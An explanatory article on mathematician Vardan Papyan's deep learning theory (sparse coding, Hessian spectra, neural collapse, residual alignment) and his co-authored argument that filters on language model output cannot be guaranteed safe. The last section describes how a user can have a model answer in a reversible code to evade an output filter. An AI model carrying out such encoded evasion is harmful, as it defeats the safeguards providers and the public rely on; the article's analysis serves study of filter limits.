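# Vardan Papyan on deep learning theory and why LLM censorship is a security problem

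## Papyan's career and early work on the structure of neural networks

Vardan Papyan is a mathematician at the University of Toronto who works on the theory of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. He is best known for describing neural collapse, a regular geometry that appears late in the training of networks that sort inputs into classes. He later argued, with four co-authors, that no filter can guarantee that a language model's output is safe, and that misuse of these models is a computer security problem. This later work has little technical overlap with his work on deep learning theory.

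Papyan studied computer science at the Technion in Haifa, where he earned a bachelor's degree in 2013 and finished a doctorate under Michael Elad in 2017. He then worked with the statistician David Donoho at Stanford until 2020, according to the University of Toronto's *Vardan Papyan* profile. He is now an assistant professor of mathematics at Toronto, cross-appointed in computer science. The Vector Institute, a centre for AI research, lists him as faculty on its *Vardan Papyan* page, and his own site adds an affiliation with the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society.

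Most of this work is joint, according to the bibliography in ML Anthology's *Papyan, Vardan*. Papyan is the sole author of the papers on the curvature of the training loss. He wrote the main paper on sparse coding with Yaniv Romano and Elad, and the early papers on neural collapse, from 2020 and 2022, with X.Y. Han and Donoho. He wrote two later papers on neural collapse in 2024, one with Robert Wu on language models and one with Quinn LeBlanc Fisher and Haoming Meng on mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of examples. The 2024 position paper on censorship lists David Glukhov as first author, followed by Ilia Shumailov, Yarin Gal, Nicolas Papernot and Papyan. Papyan and Papernot jointly supervised Glukhov as a graduate student, according to an older version of Papyan's site. A 2025 sequel includes Ziwen Han as an author but not Gal.

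In a 2022 AIhub interview, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, Han, Papyan and Donoho called their approach "data scientific", meaning that they first measure what many ordinary networks have in common and then build a mathematical model of it. Papyan's doctoral work had followed the opposite order, starting with a model and then moving to networks. The interview covers only neural collapse and does not discuss AI safety.

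### How a network classifies

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another through a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, adds an offset to each result, and applies a simple function to every entry. The most common such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, applies the same few small patterns at every position, so it needs far fewer weights.

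A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of C classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. Its last hidden layer computes a list of numbers for each input, called the input's feature. A final linear step turns the feature into C scores, one per class, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, a measure of how badly the network does on examples with known labels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. This is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training loss is the average over all examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, computes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) on a small batch of examples, adjusts all the weights slightly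 in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A language model is a network that does the same with text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It produces prose by repeatedly choosing one and appending it to the passage. In the debate about such models, a filter is a mechanism outside the model that passes, blocks or replaces text on its way in or out. Engineers also use "filter" in an unrelated sense, for the small repeated patterns in a convolutional layer, which are more clearly called "kernels".

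### Layers as sparse coding

Sparse coding is a theory of signals that predates the boom in deep learning. It assumes that a signal X, such as a sound or an image, combines a few elements from a large set, much as a chord combines a few notes from a keyboard. This is written as X = DΓ, where D is a matrix called the dictionary, its columns are the elements, or "atoms", and Γ is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. The practical task is to find Γ given X and D.

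A large dictionary usually offers many ways of writing the same signal, but a classical result guarantees that a sparse enough one is unique. The guarantee depends on the mutual coherence μ(D), the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two different atoms of length one. Coherence is 0 if all atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two of them coincide. If Γ has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ(D)) non-zero entries, no other list that sparse gives the same signal, and standard algorithms will find Γ. With a coherence of 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five non-zero entries.

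Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, which appeared in a journal the following year, connected this theory with neural networks. The link is the crudest of the algorithms for finding Γ, thresholding, and it takes only a few steps:

1. Compute the overlap of the signal with every atom, DᵀX. Since X = DΓ, the result for atom j is its true coefficient Γⱼ plus some crosstalk from the other active atoms, and low coherence keeps the crosstalk small.
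2. Choose a threshold β above the crosstalk, subtract it from every result, and set whatever is then negative to zero. For coefficients that cannot be negative, this operation is max(z − β, 0).
3. That is the formula for ReLU(z − β). The estimate of the sparse code is therefore ReLU(DᵀX − β).
4. A network layer with weights W and offsets b computes ReLU(WᵀX + b). With W = D and b = −β, the two are the same.

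Suppose the true code is (1, 0, 0) and the overlaps are 1, 0.1 and −0.05. A threshold of 0.2 gives (0.8, 0, 0), which identifies the right atom but makes its coefficient too small. Requiring non-negative coefficients loses no generality in principle, since one can add the negative of every atom to the dictionary. Fawzi and colleagues had noticed the match between ReLU and thresholding in 2015, but the extension to many layers was new.

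Papyan and colleagues assumed that a signal's sparse code has a sparse code of its own: X = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, and so on down to Γ_K. Each dictionary consists of a few small kernels shifted to every position, as in a convolutional layer. If the atoms of the first dictionary are simple marks, the second dictionary combines them into larger units, which they call "molecules". Thresholding one level after another is the same computation that a convolutional network performs on an input.

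The classical bound is almost useless for a whole image because it would allow only a tiny number of non-zero coefficients in total. Papyan and his co-authors therefore count the non-zero coefficients that can affect each small patch, and require only that the largest of these counts stay below ½(1 + 1/μ(Dᵢ)) at every layer i. Under that condition, the whole set of codes Γ₁, …, Γ_K is unique.

The guarantee that the network's own computation finds these codes is weaker. The authors prove that layered thresholding finds the correct non-zero positions and stays within a known distance of the true values, but only under a stricter condition that also depends on the ratio of the smallest coefficient to the largest. The error bound grows from layer to layer and is not zero even for a noiseless input. Their proof is also for a two-sided version of ReLU that keeps large negative values, so it covers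 a slightly different network from the usual one. A slower procedure, layered basis pursuit, solves a small optimisation problem at each layer and recovers the codes exactly under the original condition when there is no noise.

The paper gives little reason to think that real networks meet these assumptions. Its experiments use synthetic signals built to satisfy the model, with a single kernel per layer whose copies are spaced six positions apart. The coherence was 0.000244 in the first layer and 0.00433 in the later ones. At those values the uniqueness condition would permit about 2,000 and 115 non-zero entries per neighbourhood, and the signals had at most 8. Nothing guarantees such low coherence in a trained network. A smooth kernel overlaps heavily with a copy of itself one pixel away, and at a coherence of 0.5 the condition allows a single non-zero entry. Even on the synthetic signals,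 the forward pass (layered thresholding) no longer found the right positions with five layers, because the spread of coefficient sizes became too wide, though basis pursuit still did. *Towards an understanding of CNNs* (2018), which extends the analysis, treats weak bounds as a common difficulty with convolutional matrices and obtains its own results by multiplying the dictionaries by random matrices.

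Papyan and colleagues also take the weights as given, so their theory does not explain why training should arrive at a good dictionary. It is best read as an account of what a ReLU layer would accomplish under ideal conditions, not as a theorem about the networks people use. The account is still useful because it gives the layer's formula a purpose.

### Measuring the curvature of the loss

At Stanford, Papyan turned to trained networks themselves. He measured the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. If the loss is pictured as a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, the gradient gives the slope at a point and the Hessian gives the curvature. The Hessian's eigenvalues, together called its spectrum, are the curvatures along a special set of perpendicular directions. A large eigenvalue means a steep-sided valley, and one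 near zero means flat ground. Researchers cared about the curvature because of an old conjecture that networks in flat valleys do better on new data, and because knowing the steep directions might speed up training.

Levent Sagun and colleagues had computed such spectra in 2016 and 2017 for networks with a few thousand weights. Most eigenvalues formed a continuous bulk near zero, and a few large outliers stood apart from it. The number of outliers often equaled the number of classes. Nobody could be sure that this pattern would hold in networks thousands of times larger.

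VGG11, a standard image classifier, has 28 million weights, so its Hessian has nearly 800 trillion entries, too many for any computer to store in the ordinary way. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, instead used the Lanczos algorithm, a method from 1950 that only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors. Computing such a product for a Hessian takes about as much computation as a gradient. The procedure starts with a random vector, multiplies repeatedly, 128 times in most of these measurements, and builds a small 128 × 128 matrix from the results. It then replaces each eigenvalue of the small matrix with a suitably weighted narrow bell curve, and the sum of the curves approximates the density of the full spectrum.

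Papyan also left out a computationally demanding correction step, so the program needed to keep only three long vectors in memory and ran on a single graphics processor. Omitting the step produces some spurious duplicate eigenvalues, but the approximation still matched the exact results well on artificial matrices small enough to calculate exactly. Because the bell curves blur individual values, he extracted the C largest eigenvalues separately with another method.

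The measurements covered VGG11 and ResNet18, another standard image network, on four collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (photographs). The bulk and the outliers both appeared at full scale. Papyan wrote that the number of outliers is "arguably" equal to the number of classes.

To find where the outliers come from, he wrote the Hessian as the sum of two parts. One part, G, reflects the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's scores. The other, which he later called E, reflects the curvature of the scores as functions of the weights. When he removed G, the outliers disappeared, and when he removed E, most of the bulk disappeared. E was never negligible, contrary to an earlier suggestion that G alone might approximate the Hessian well.

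### Why the outliers number about C

Papyan (2019) explained this in a second paper, *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*. The paper starts from the fact that G is a weighted average of products ggᵀ, with one gradient-like vector g for each training example and each of the C possible labels. In the simplest version, the vectors for a photograph of a cat give the directions the weights would move if the photograph were labeled "dog", "truck", and so on.

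This formula does not subtract the mean of the vectors, so the means affect the spectrum. Averaging the vectors for each pair of true class and supposed label gives C² averages. The averages for which the supposed label is the true one are close to zero after training and can be ignored. Papyan found that the rest fall into C tight clusters, one per true class, whose centres are far apart. A matrix built from C centres has at most C non-zero eigenvalues. If the centres are long compared with the scatter around them, those eigenvalues are much larger than the rest and appear as C outliers.

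The evidence is broad for its time. It comes from 18,000 training runs, covering three networks, three datasets, twenty training-set sizes and a hundred learning rates. Papyan kept only the best learning rate in each case, which left 180 networks to analyse. The eigenvalues computed from the cluster centres were close to the measured outliers, with a small gap of a kind familiar from random matrix theory. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots for ten randomly chosen classes. In these plots, the averages group by supposed label early in training and by true class only later, around epoch 10 for one network and epoch 18 for the other (an epoch is one pass through the data).

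In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) refined the picture and extended it from gradients to weights and the outputs of individual layers. The full pattern has four parts, though not every quantity shows all four.

| Part of the spectrum | Number of eigenvalues | With ten classes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest outlier | 1 | 1 | The average over everything |
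| Main outliers | C − 1 | 9 | Differences between the class averages |
| "Mini-bulk" | C(C − 1) | 90 | Differences between supposed labels within a class |
| Main bulk | The rest | The rest | Differences between individual examples |

The method was again to remove one component at a time and see which part of the plot disappeared. Because the components add up exactly, this is good evidence about where a part of the spectrum comes from, but it does not explain why training makes the class averages so large. The experiments also used simplified conditions, with equal numbers of examples in each class and without the random cropping and flipping of images that practitioners normally use.

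Papyan proved the pattern in one simple case. The classifier has no hidden layers, and each class has its own centre at distance t from the origin, with all the centres perpendicular and random noise around them. The classifier gives a total probability α to the wrong classes, in equal shares. Apart from a common factor, the eigenvalues of the expected G are then t²(1 − α) + b for the C outliers, t²/C + b for the mini-bulk and b for the main bulk, where b = 2 − αC/(C − 1); any others are zero. With ten classes, t = 10 and α = 0.1, these are about 92, 12 and 2. The outliers lie further from the bulk when the classes are better separated, so Papyan holds that the ratio between the outliers and the bulk predicts classification errors. For deep networks this is an extrapolation from a toy model, although his measurements are consistent with it.

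Those measurements tracked the data through an eight-layer network. In the early layers, variation between examples obscured the class averages, but the averages grew with depth until they stood out from it. They also became more similar in strength and, after subtracting the overall average, closer to perpendicular.

Papyan concluded that the Hessian, which he had been studying himself, is about the most complicated object one could choose, because it mixes all the layers together and multiplies the structure of the layer outputs by that of the error signals. He also considered eigenvalues a poor tool, because the outliers can sink into the bulk, or fail to form at all when there are more classes than dimensions, while the class means can still be measured. He advised researchers to study individual layers and look at class means directly. In the same year, he, Han and Donoho did this for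 the last hidden layer and found neural collapse.

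## Neural collapse in image classifiers and language models

Neural collapse appears when training continues after an image classifier labels all its training images correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the features of each class then gather at their class mean, the average feature of all training examples with that label. They also found that the class means move as far apart as possible.

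### The four properties

Write h for the feature of a training example, μ_c for the mean of class c, and μ_G for the average of all the class means. The network's final linear step gives class c the score ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights, b_c is an offset and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. Neural collapse consists of four trends:

- NC1, variability collapse: the scatter of features around their class means, Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, shrinks towards zero.
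- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame: the centred class means μ_c − μ_G approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.
- NC3, self-duality: the weights w_c line up with the centred class means, so that the two differ only by a common scale factor.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean is closest to h.

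The authors measured the scatter relative to the spacing between the class means, because enlarging all the features would increase the scatter without making the classes harder to tell apart.

The cosine in NC2 follows from the centred class means adding up to zero. If every pair of C unit vectors meets at the same angle θ, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)cos θ. Setting this to zero gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1). No wider common angle is possible, because a squared length cannot be negative. The angle is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 degrees for three, about 96 degrees for ten, and just over 90 degrees for a thousand. The arrangement needs C − 1 dimensions.

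Papyan and his co-authors proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the final linear step is the best one for the features it receives. For NC4, the squared distance from h to the mean of class c is ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖². Once the centred means have equal length, only the middle term differs between classes, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest inner product. The linear step gives the highest score to that same class when its weights match the centred means.

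They also proved that this arrangement resists noise better than any other. Suppose a designer can place C class means anywhere within distance one of the origin, and random noise of size σ then disturbs each feature. As the noise vanishes, the error rate of the best linear classifier shrinks roughly like e^(−β/σ²). The largest possible β is C/(4(C − 1)), which only the simplex arrangement achieves. The theorem describes an ideal design and doesn't explain why training should find it.

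### The experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, SVHN, STL10 and ImageNet). For each of the 21 pairs of dataset and architecture, they kept the learning rate with the lowest final test error. Every class had the same number of examples, and they did not randomly alter the images during training. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. The "terminal phase" began when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, since mislabeled images can prevent perfect accuracy.

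The measures of all four properties moved towards their limits and continued to do so well into the terminal phase. The shrinking scatter helps explain the Hessian outliers that Papyan had measured earlier.

The evidence for the claimed benefits is weaker. Between the start of the terminal phase and the last epoch, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points and a mean of 0.50. It fell in three of the 21 cases, two of them on ImageNet, the hardest dataset: DenseNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38% and ResNet from 65.41% to 64.45%. Papyan and his coauthors measured robustness as the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer, as a fraction of the image's size. This rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks account for most of the average gain. The experiments had no comparison group in which training continued without collapse, so they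 cannot show that collapse caused the improvements that coincided with it.

### The central path

Because cross-entropy is hard to analyse, Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) studied squared error instead in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*. This loss measures the squared difference between the network's scores and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Networks trained with it also collapse, usually faster than with cross-entropy. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

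With squared error, there is an exact formula for the best final linear step, given any set of features H. Call it W_LS(H). The loss for the actual weights W then splits into two parts:

L(W, H) = L_LS(H) + L⊥(W, H)

L_LS is the loss the network would have with the best linear step. L⊥ is the extra loss from using W instead, and it is zero only when W = W_LS(H). L_LS splits again into a part from the scatter within classes and a part from badly placed class means.

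The paper tracks these quantities for three architectures on five datasets with ten classes each. L⊥ soon became negligible next to L_LS, so the linear step stayed close to its best value while the features kept changing. The part of the loss due to the placement of the class means fell fastest, so the networks mostly spread out their class means early and then compressed features around them for the rest of training. Two of the three architectures behaved irregularly on STL10, which has larger images.

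The "central path" is the set of states in which L⊥ is exactly zero. To find out how features would move along it, the authors divided the class means by the scatter to get a signal-to-noise matrix. Each of its C − 1 non-zero singular values ω measures how well separated the classes are in one direction. They showed that each obeys

c₁ log ω + c₂ω² + c₃ω⁴ = a + t

where t is training time, the positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the same for every direction, and a depends on the starting point. Late in training the fourth-power term dominates, so ω grows like the fourth root of t. The classes become infinitely well separated relative to their scatter, which is NC1. The starting points also matter less and less, so the singular values become equal in proportion, which gives NC2. For example, take c₃ = 1 and ignore the smaller terms. A direction with a = 100 is then about 19% ahead of one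 with a = 0 at t = 100, but only 0.25% ahead at t = 10,000.

This is an exact solution for an idealised kind of training. It assumes that the network stays exactly on the central path, large weights are not penalised, and features can move freely. It also rescales the features continuously to keep the scatter constant. This rescaling does not change the best linear classifier's predictions, but ordinary training does not include it. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) later proved that a measure of within-class variability falls steadily to zero under gradient flow on the central path.

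### The unconstrained features model

The main explanation for neural collapse, the unconstrained features model, also assumes that features can move freely. Dustin Mixon and colleagues proposed it in 2020. A real network can move its features only by changing the weights of earlier layers, but the model leaves those layers out and lets training adjust each feature directly, along with the final weights. The reasoning is that a large network is flexible enough to put its features almost anywhere.

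In this model, collapse is the best solution. A proof in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) relies on convexity, the property that makes an even split cheaper than an uneven one:

1. For an example of class k, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + Σ e^(−s_j)), where s_j is the margin by which the correct score exceeds the score of wrong class j.
2. Because e^(−s) is convex, the loss for a given average margin is lowest when all the margins are equal, so no wrong class is a closer rival than another.
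3. The loss is also a convex function of that average margin, so the total is lowest when every example has the same one.
4. Limits on the size of the weights and features cap the margins, and the best use of a limited size is to point each feature along the weights for its own class. The conditions for reaching the minimum are together the same as neural collapse.

The model contains only labels, not images, so it would predict the same collapse for a network that memorised randomly assigned labels. It can therefore explain why training leads to collapse, but not why a collapsed network should do well on new images.

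### Collapse on new images

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argued that collapse mainly describes how networks fit their training data. They defined two versions of collapse on new data. In strong test collapse, every new input lands exactly on the mean of its correct class. This cannot realistically happen for every size of training set, because a network trained on ten images would then classify as well as any method could. Weak test collapse only requires each new input to land on one of C points, which may be the wrong one.

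They found neither in their experiments on five image datasets. The scatter on training images approached zero in many cases but not all, while the scatter on test images stayed much larger. When they increased the CIFAR10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the scatter fell on test images and rose on training images. They caution that they compared networks after a finite amount of training, and that the training scatter might vanish in every case if training continued forever.

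Han and colleagues had found that features of test images do cluster, but more slowly and less tightly than those of training images. The two sets of measurements are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about whether it counts as collapse when the spread of the features shrinks but stays well above zero.

Hui and his co-authors also tested whether collapsed features are useful for other tasks. They trained a network to separate CIFAR10 animals from vehicles, saved it at several stages, and retrained each version to recognise eight individual categories. The more collapsed versions did worse, and a similar test with odd and even digits gave the same result. One reason is that if all animals end up at a single point, the features no longer distinguish cats from frogs. The experiment used coarse labels that favour this outcome, and the more collapsed versions had also trained for longer,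 but the result still refutes the idea that collapse always improves features.

Collapse on training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Networks that see each example at most once can perform well without collapsing, and one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training data and guesses at random elsewhere. Still, collapse and good performance can occur together. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) proved that training a certain three-layer network achieves both NC1 and vanishing test error when the classes are well separated in the data. The result depends heavily on that separation.

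### Collapse and depth

In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues saw earlier layers collapse too, but later in training and less completely than the last layer. Theorists have since asked whether collapse is still the best solution when the model includes many layers.

Neural collapse is generally not optimal for plain networks with more than two classes. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. A collapsed solution uses C − 1 directions for C classes, and a plain network must carry each direction through every layer, which adds to the penalty each time. An arrangement that uses fewer directions can have a lower total loss, even though it separates the classes less well. Connall Garrod and Jonathan Keating examined why networks collapse despite this "low-rank bias". In their analysis, published at NeurIPS 2025, collapsed solutions are more common in the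 loss landscape than the alternatives.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) showed that depth is also a cause. In deep networks without ReLUs, trained without any penalty, depth alone favours arrangements with fewer directions, because these pass their size through repeated multiplication more efficiently. Greater width has the opposite effect in randomly initialised networks. This may help explain why wide networks collapse in practice, although the theory covers much simpler networks.

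The answer is different for networks with residual connections, such as residual networks (ResNets) and transformers, the architecture behind language models. Each block in these networks computes a correction and adds it to its input, h → h + F(h). In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that the best solutions for both architectures approach collapse as depth increases.

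A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose L blocks must together multiply a number by e^a. Each block can multiply it by about 1 + a/L, using a weight of a/L. The total penalty on the squared weights is then L × (a/L)² = a²/L. For a = 2, this is 0.4 with ten blocks and 0.04 with a hundred. A deep enough residual network can therefore move features almost anywhere with almost no penalty, as the unconstrained features model assumes. This is the best justification so far for using that model.

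The proof concerns only the best possible solutions, which training may not find. With the more common design of two linear layers per block, it also requires the penalty to weaken as the network gets deeper. Without this condition, collapse fails on at least one dataset. In the paper's experiments with networks of 2 to 34 blocks, deeper networks did show more collapse.

### Residual alignment

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, measured how trained ResNets move features from block to block. Their main tool was the residual Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a block's correction changes when its input changes slightly. The singular vectors of this matrix give the directions to which the block responds most and the directions in which it pushes, and the singular values give the strength of the response. They found four regularities:

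- RA1: the successive representations of an image lie on a straight line at equal distances.
- RA2: the top singular vectors line up with each other, both within a block and across blocks.
- RA3: in fully connected networks, each Jacobian has at most C significant directions.
- RA4: the top singular value shrinks in inverse proportion to depth, to about 1/i at block i.

RA1 follows from the others in a simple case. If the representation at block i has moved i steps along a line, a block that adds 1/i of the representation back to it moves it one step further. The paper compares the network to a set of conveyor belts, one for each class.

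To test what causes the alignment, Li and Papyan trained eight-block networks with and without residual connections. They used eight blocks because sixteen-block networks failed to train without the connections. The singular vectors of different blocks no longer lined up when the connections were removed, which is good evidence that alignment depends on residual connections. The evidence for a link with neural collapse is weaker. The two appear together in trained networks, but Li and Papyan leave open whether one leads to the other. They also state that alignment occurs in networks that generalize well, yet their fully connected networks reached only 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR10, against 88.5% for a convolutional version.

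Papyan later extended this approach to language models. *Transformer Block Coupling* (2025), which he wrote with Murdock Aubry, Haoming Meng and Anton Sugolov, reports that the blocks of many trained transformers show a similar alignment, and that this alignment is stronger in models that perform better.

### Linguistic collapse

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, asked whether such models collapse even though they violate all the usual conditions:

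- There are too many classes. A simplex arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions, but vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and features have far fewer dimensions.
- The classes are unequal, since some tokens are far more common than others.
- The same context can precede different tokens. In the dataset they used, over half of the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three-quarters of those cases.
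- Training stops early, usually after a few passes through the data at most, long before the training error could reach zero.

Ambiguous contexts are a fundamental obstacle to neural collapse in language models. Súkeník and colleagues point out that theory does not predict collapse when one context has several possible continuations. At most, one would expect a model to move partway toward it.

Wu and Papyan trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that uses 29,233 different tokens. They trained models of 30 sizes, from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, with features of 64 to 1,024 dimensions, for one, three or ten epochs. Since a perfect simplex was impossible, they also measured how uniformly the class means spread over a sphere. For self-duality, they also measured whether the weights match the class means equally well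 for all tokens, which they call uniform duality.

Larger models and longer training generally brought the models closer to collapse, and most of the measures improved along with validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. This could be simply because larger models do better on both, so the researchers trained 21 copies of one model, with two layers and 768 dimensions, that differed only in the random order of the training data. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in validation loss among these copies that each measure accounts for.

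| Measure | Change as models grew | R² at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter within classes (NC1) | Fell | 0.19 |
| Equal lengths of class means (NC2) | Improved | 0.03 |
| Equal angles between class means (NC2) | Became less equal | 0.22 |
| Uniform spread over a sphere | Improved | 0.49 |
| Match of weights and class means (NC3) | No consistent change | 0.32 |
| Uniform duality | Improved | 0.00 |
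| Agreement with the nearest class mean (NC4) | Rose | 0.49 |

Five of the seven correlations pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. With seven tests, a stricter threshold of about 0.007 is more appropriate, and only uniform spread, NC3 and NC4 meet it. Uniform duality improves with size but is unrelated to performance among models of the same size, while NC3, the other measure of duality, shows the reverse. A measure that improves as models grow therefore may not distinguish better models from worse ones.

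The fixed-size comparison is the paper's best evidence for a link between collapse and performance, but it covers one small model trained for a single epoch. Wu and Papyan did not test models after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

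## Whether a filter can decide that an output is safe

Papyan and his four co-authors treat a language model as something that turns one string of text into another, and ask what an outside mechanism can establish about those strings. They first made their case in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) and revised it in *Position* (2024), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They give two arguments that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning, one from the theory of computation and one from the use of codes.

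### The definition of censorship

A provider first chooses a set P of permitted strings. A censorship mechanism is then a function f that takes any string x and returns

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted string such as "I am unable to answer". Providers can apply f to users' prompts, to the model's answers or to both, with a different P for each. The word has no political meaning here, so a mechanism that blocks malware counts as censorship. By definition f never makes a mistake, and the dispute is over whether any real procedure can compute it.

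Semantic censorship depends on what a string means or does, as in a rule against explaining how to commit tax fraud. Syntactic censorship depends only on a string's form, as in a rule against listed words. A computer can easily check a syntactic rule, but a text can satisfy it and still carry forbidden content. Many existing filters therefore use another language model to judge meaning, and both arguments are against these filters.

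The definition excludes training a model to refuse and methods that inspect a model's internal calculations. Glukhov and colleagues exclude the inspection methods because internal signals are at best a proxy for what a string contains, so they cannot support a guarantee.

### Undecidable programs

Language models often write code, and a provider may want to block code that would act as malware. Whether the code is permitted depends on what it does when it runs.

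The paper makes this precise using Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. Some yes-or-no problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. If a program H always predicted this correctly, a programmer could write a second program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts that it will finish and stopping if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about this second program, so no such H can exist.

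Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof shows that a perfect filter would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program A and ask whether it ever finishes.
2. Write a program B that runs A, discards the result, and then prints a forbidden word.
3. If A finishes, B prints the word. If A never finishes, B prints nothing, which is permitted.
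4. A filter that always judged B correctly would therefore reveal whether A finishes, which no algorithm can do in every case.

It is easy to check whether a string is a properly written program. A filter that could decide whether each string belongs to P could therefore do the same for each program, so Rice's theorem rules out such a filter. The argument applies to both prompts and answers.

Papyan and his coauthors concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, because their memory is finite. A program with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so it must either finish or repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps. This limit is little help in practice, because 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

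A more serious weakness is that Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter can still block every forbidden program if it may reject any program it cannot verify. The Linux kernel does this with certain small programs that users load into it, rejecting any that its checker cannot show to be safe. In the paper's terms, such a filter enforces a smaller permitted set inside P. It also rejects some useful programs, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many.

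The result also applies only to programs, as both versions of the paper state. Yet the 2024 paper's summary of the argument says that no algorithm can "universally determine the permissibility of text". This is literally true, because text includes programs, but it does not show that a letter or a recipe is hard to judge.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to malware detection, where malware writers work hard to evade detection and no general method recognises every malicious program. The analogy also suggests that an imperfect filter can be useful, as antivirus software is. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be unable to find or exploit the unverifiable cases, and that demanding verifiability everywhere may be "overly conservative".

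### Answers in code

The second argument avoids infinite machines by considering only strings of at most n tokens. It relies on two premises:

- Invariance: if a string x is forbidden, then any reversible encoding g(x) is forbidden too, provided the user knows how to decode it.
- Instruction following: a user can describe g to the model, and the model will then reply with g(x) in place of its ordinary answer x.

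Papyan and his coauthors conclude that if the user may know a decoding rule that the filter does not, P, the set of permitted strings, must either be empty or contain every string. The proof is short and can be illustrated with four meaningless strings. Suppose the only possible answers are "blik", "dorn", "fesp" and "wumo", and the provider permits the first two.

1. Let g swap "blik" with "fesp" and "dorn" with "wumo". Applying g twice restores the original, so it is reversible.
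2. The model outputs "blik". This could be a plain answer, or it could be "fesp" in code.
3. The user may know the code. By invariance, "fesp" in code is forbidden, so the filter must treat "blik" as forbidden.
4. The same reasoning applies to "dorn". Nothing is permitted, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The contradiction disappears only if the provider originally permitted every string or none. One forbidden string is enough to cause it, because for any permitted string, some code swaps the two. This applies to refusal messages too, so if P, the set of permitted strings, is empty, the filter cannot return even a refusal.

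The logic is sound, but step 3 is much stricter than any provider needs to be, because it forbids any string that could be a coded message. By that standard a post office would have to ban "weather lovely" from postcards, since two spies might have agreed on a meaning for it. Invariance also makes permission depend on what the reader knows, while the original definition made it a fixed property of the string. The conclusion is better read as a claim that a filter cannot tell from an output alone whether it hides something. The paper's own summary is close to that, because it applies only when an answer "could have been produced" by a code unknown to the filter.

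The code in the example also requires the user to know in advance which strings are permitted and which are forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually lack this knowledge and would use a general-purpose code instead. A simple code of that kind tends to turn prose into visible gibberish, which a filter can reject because of its form.

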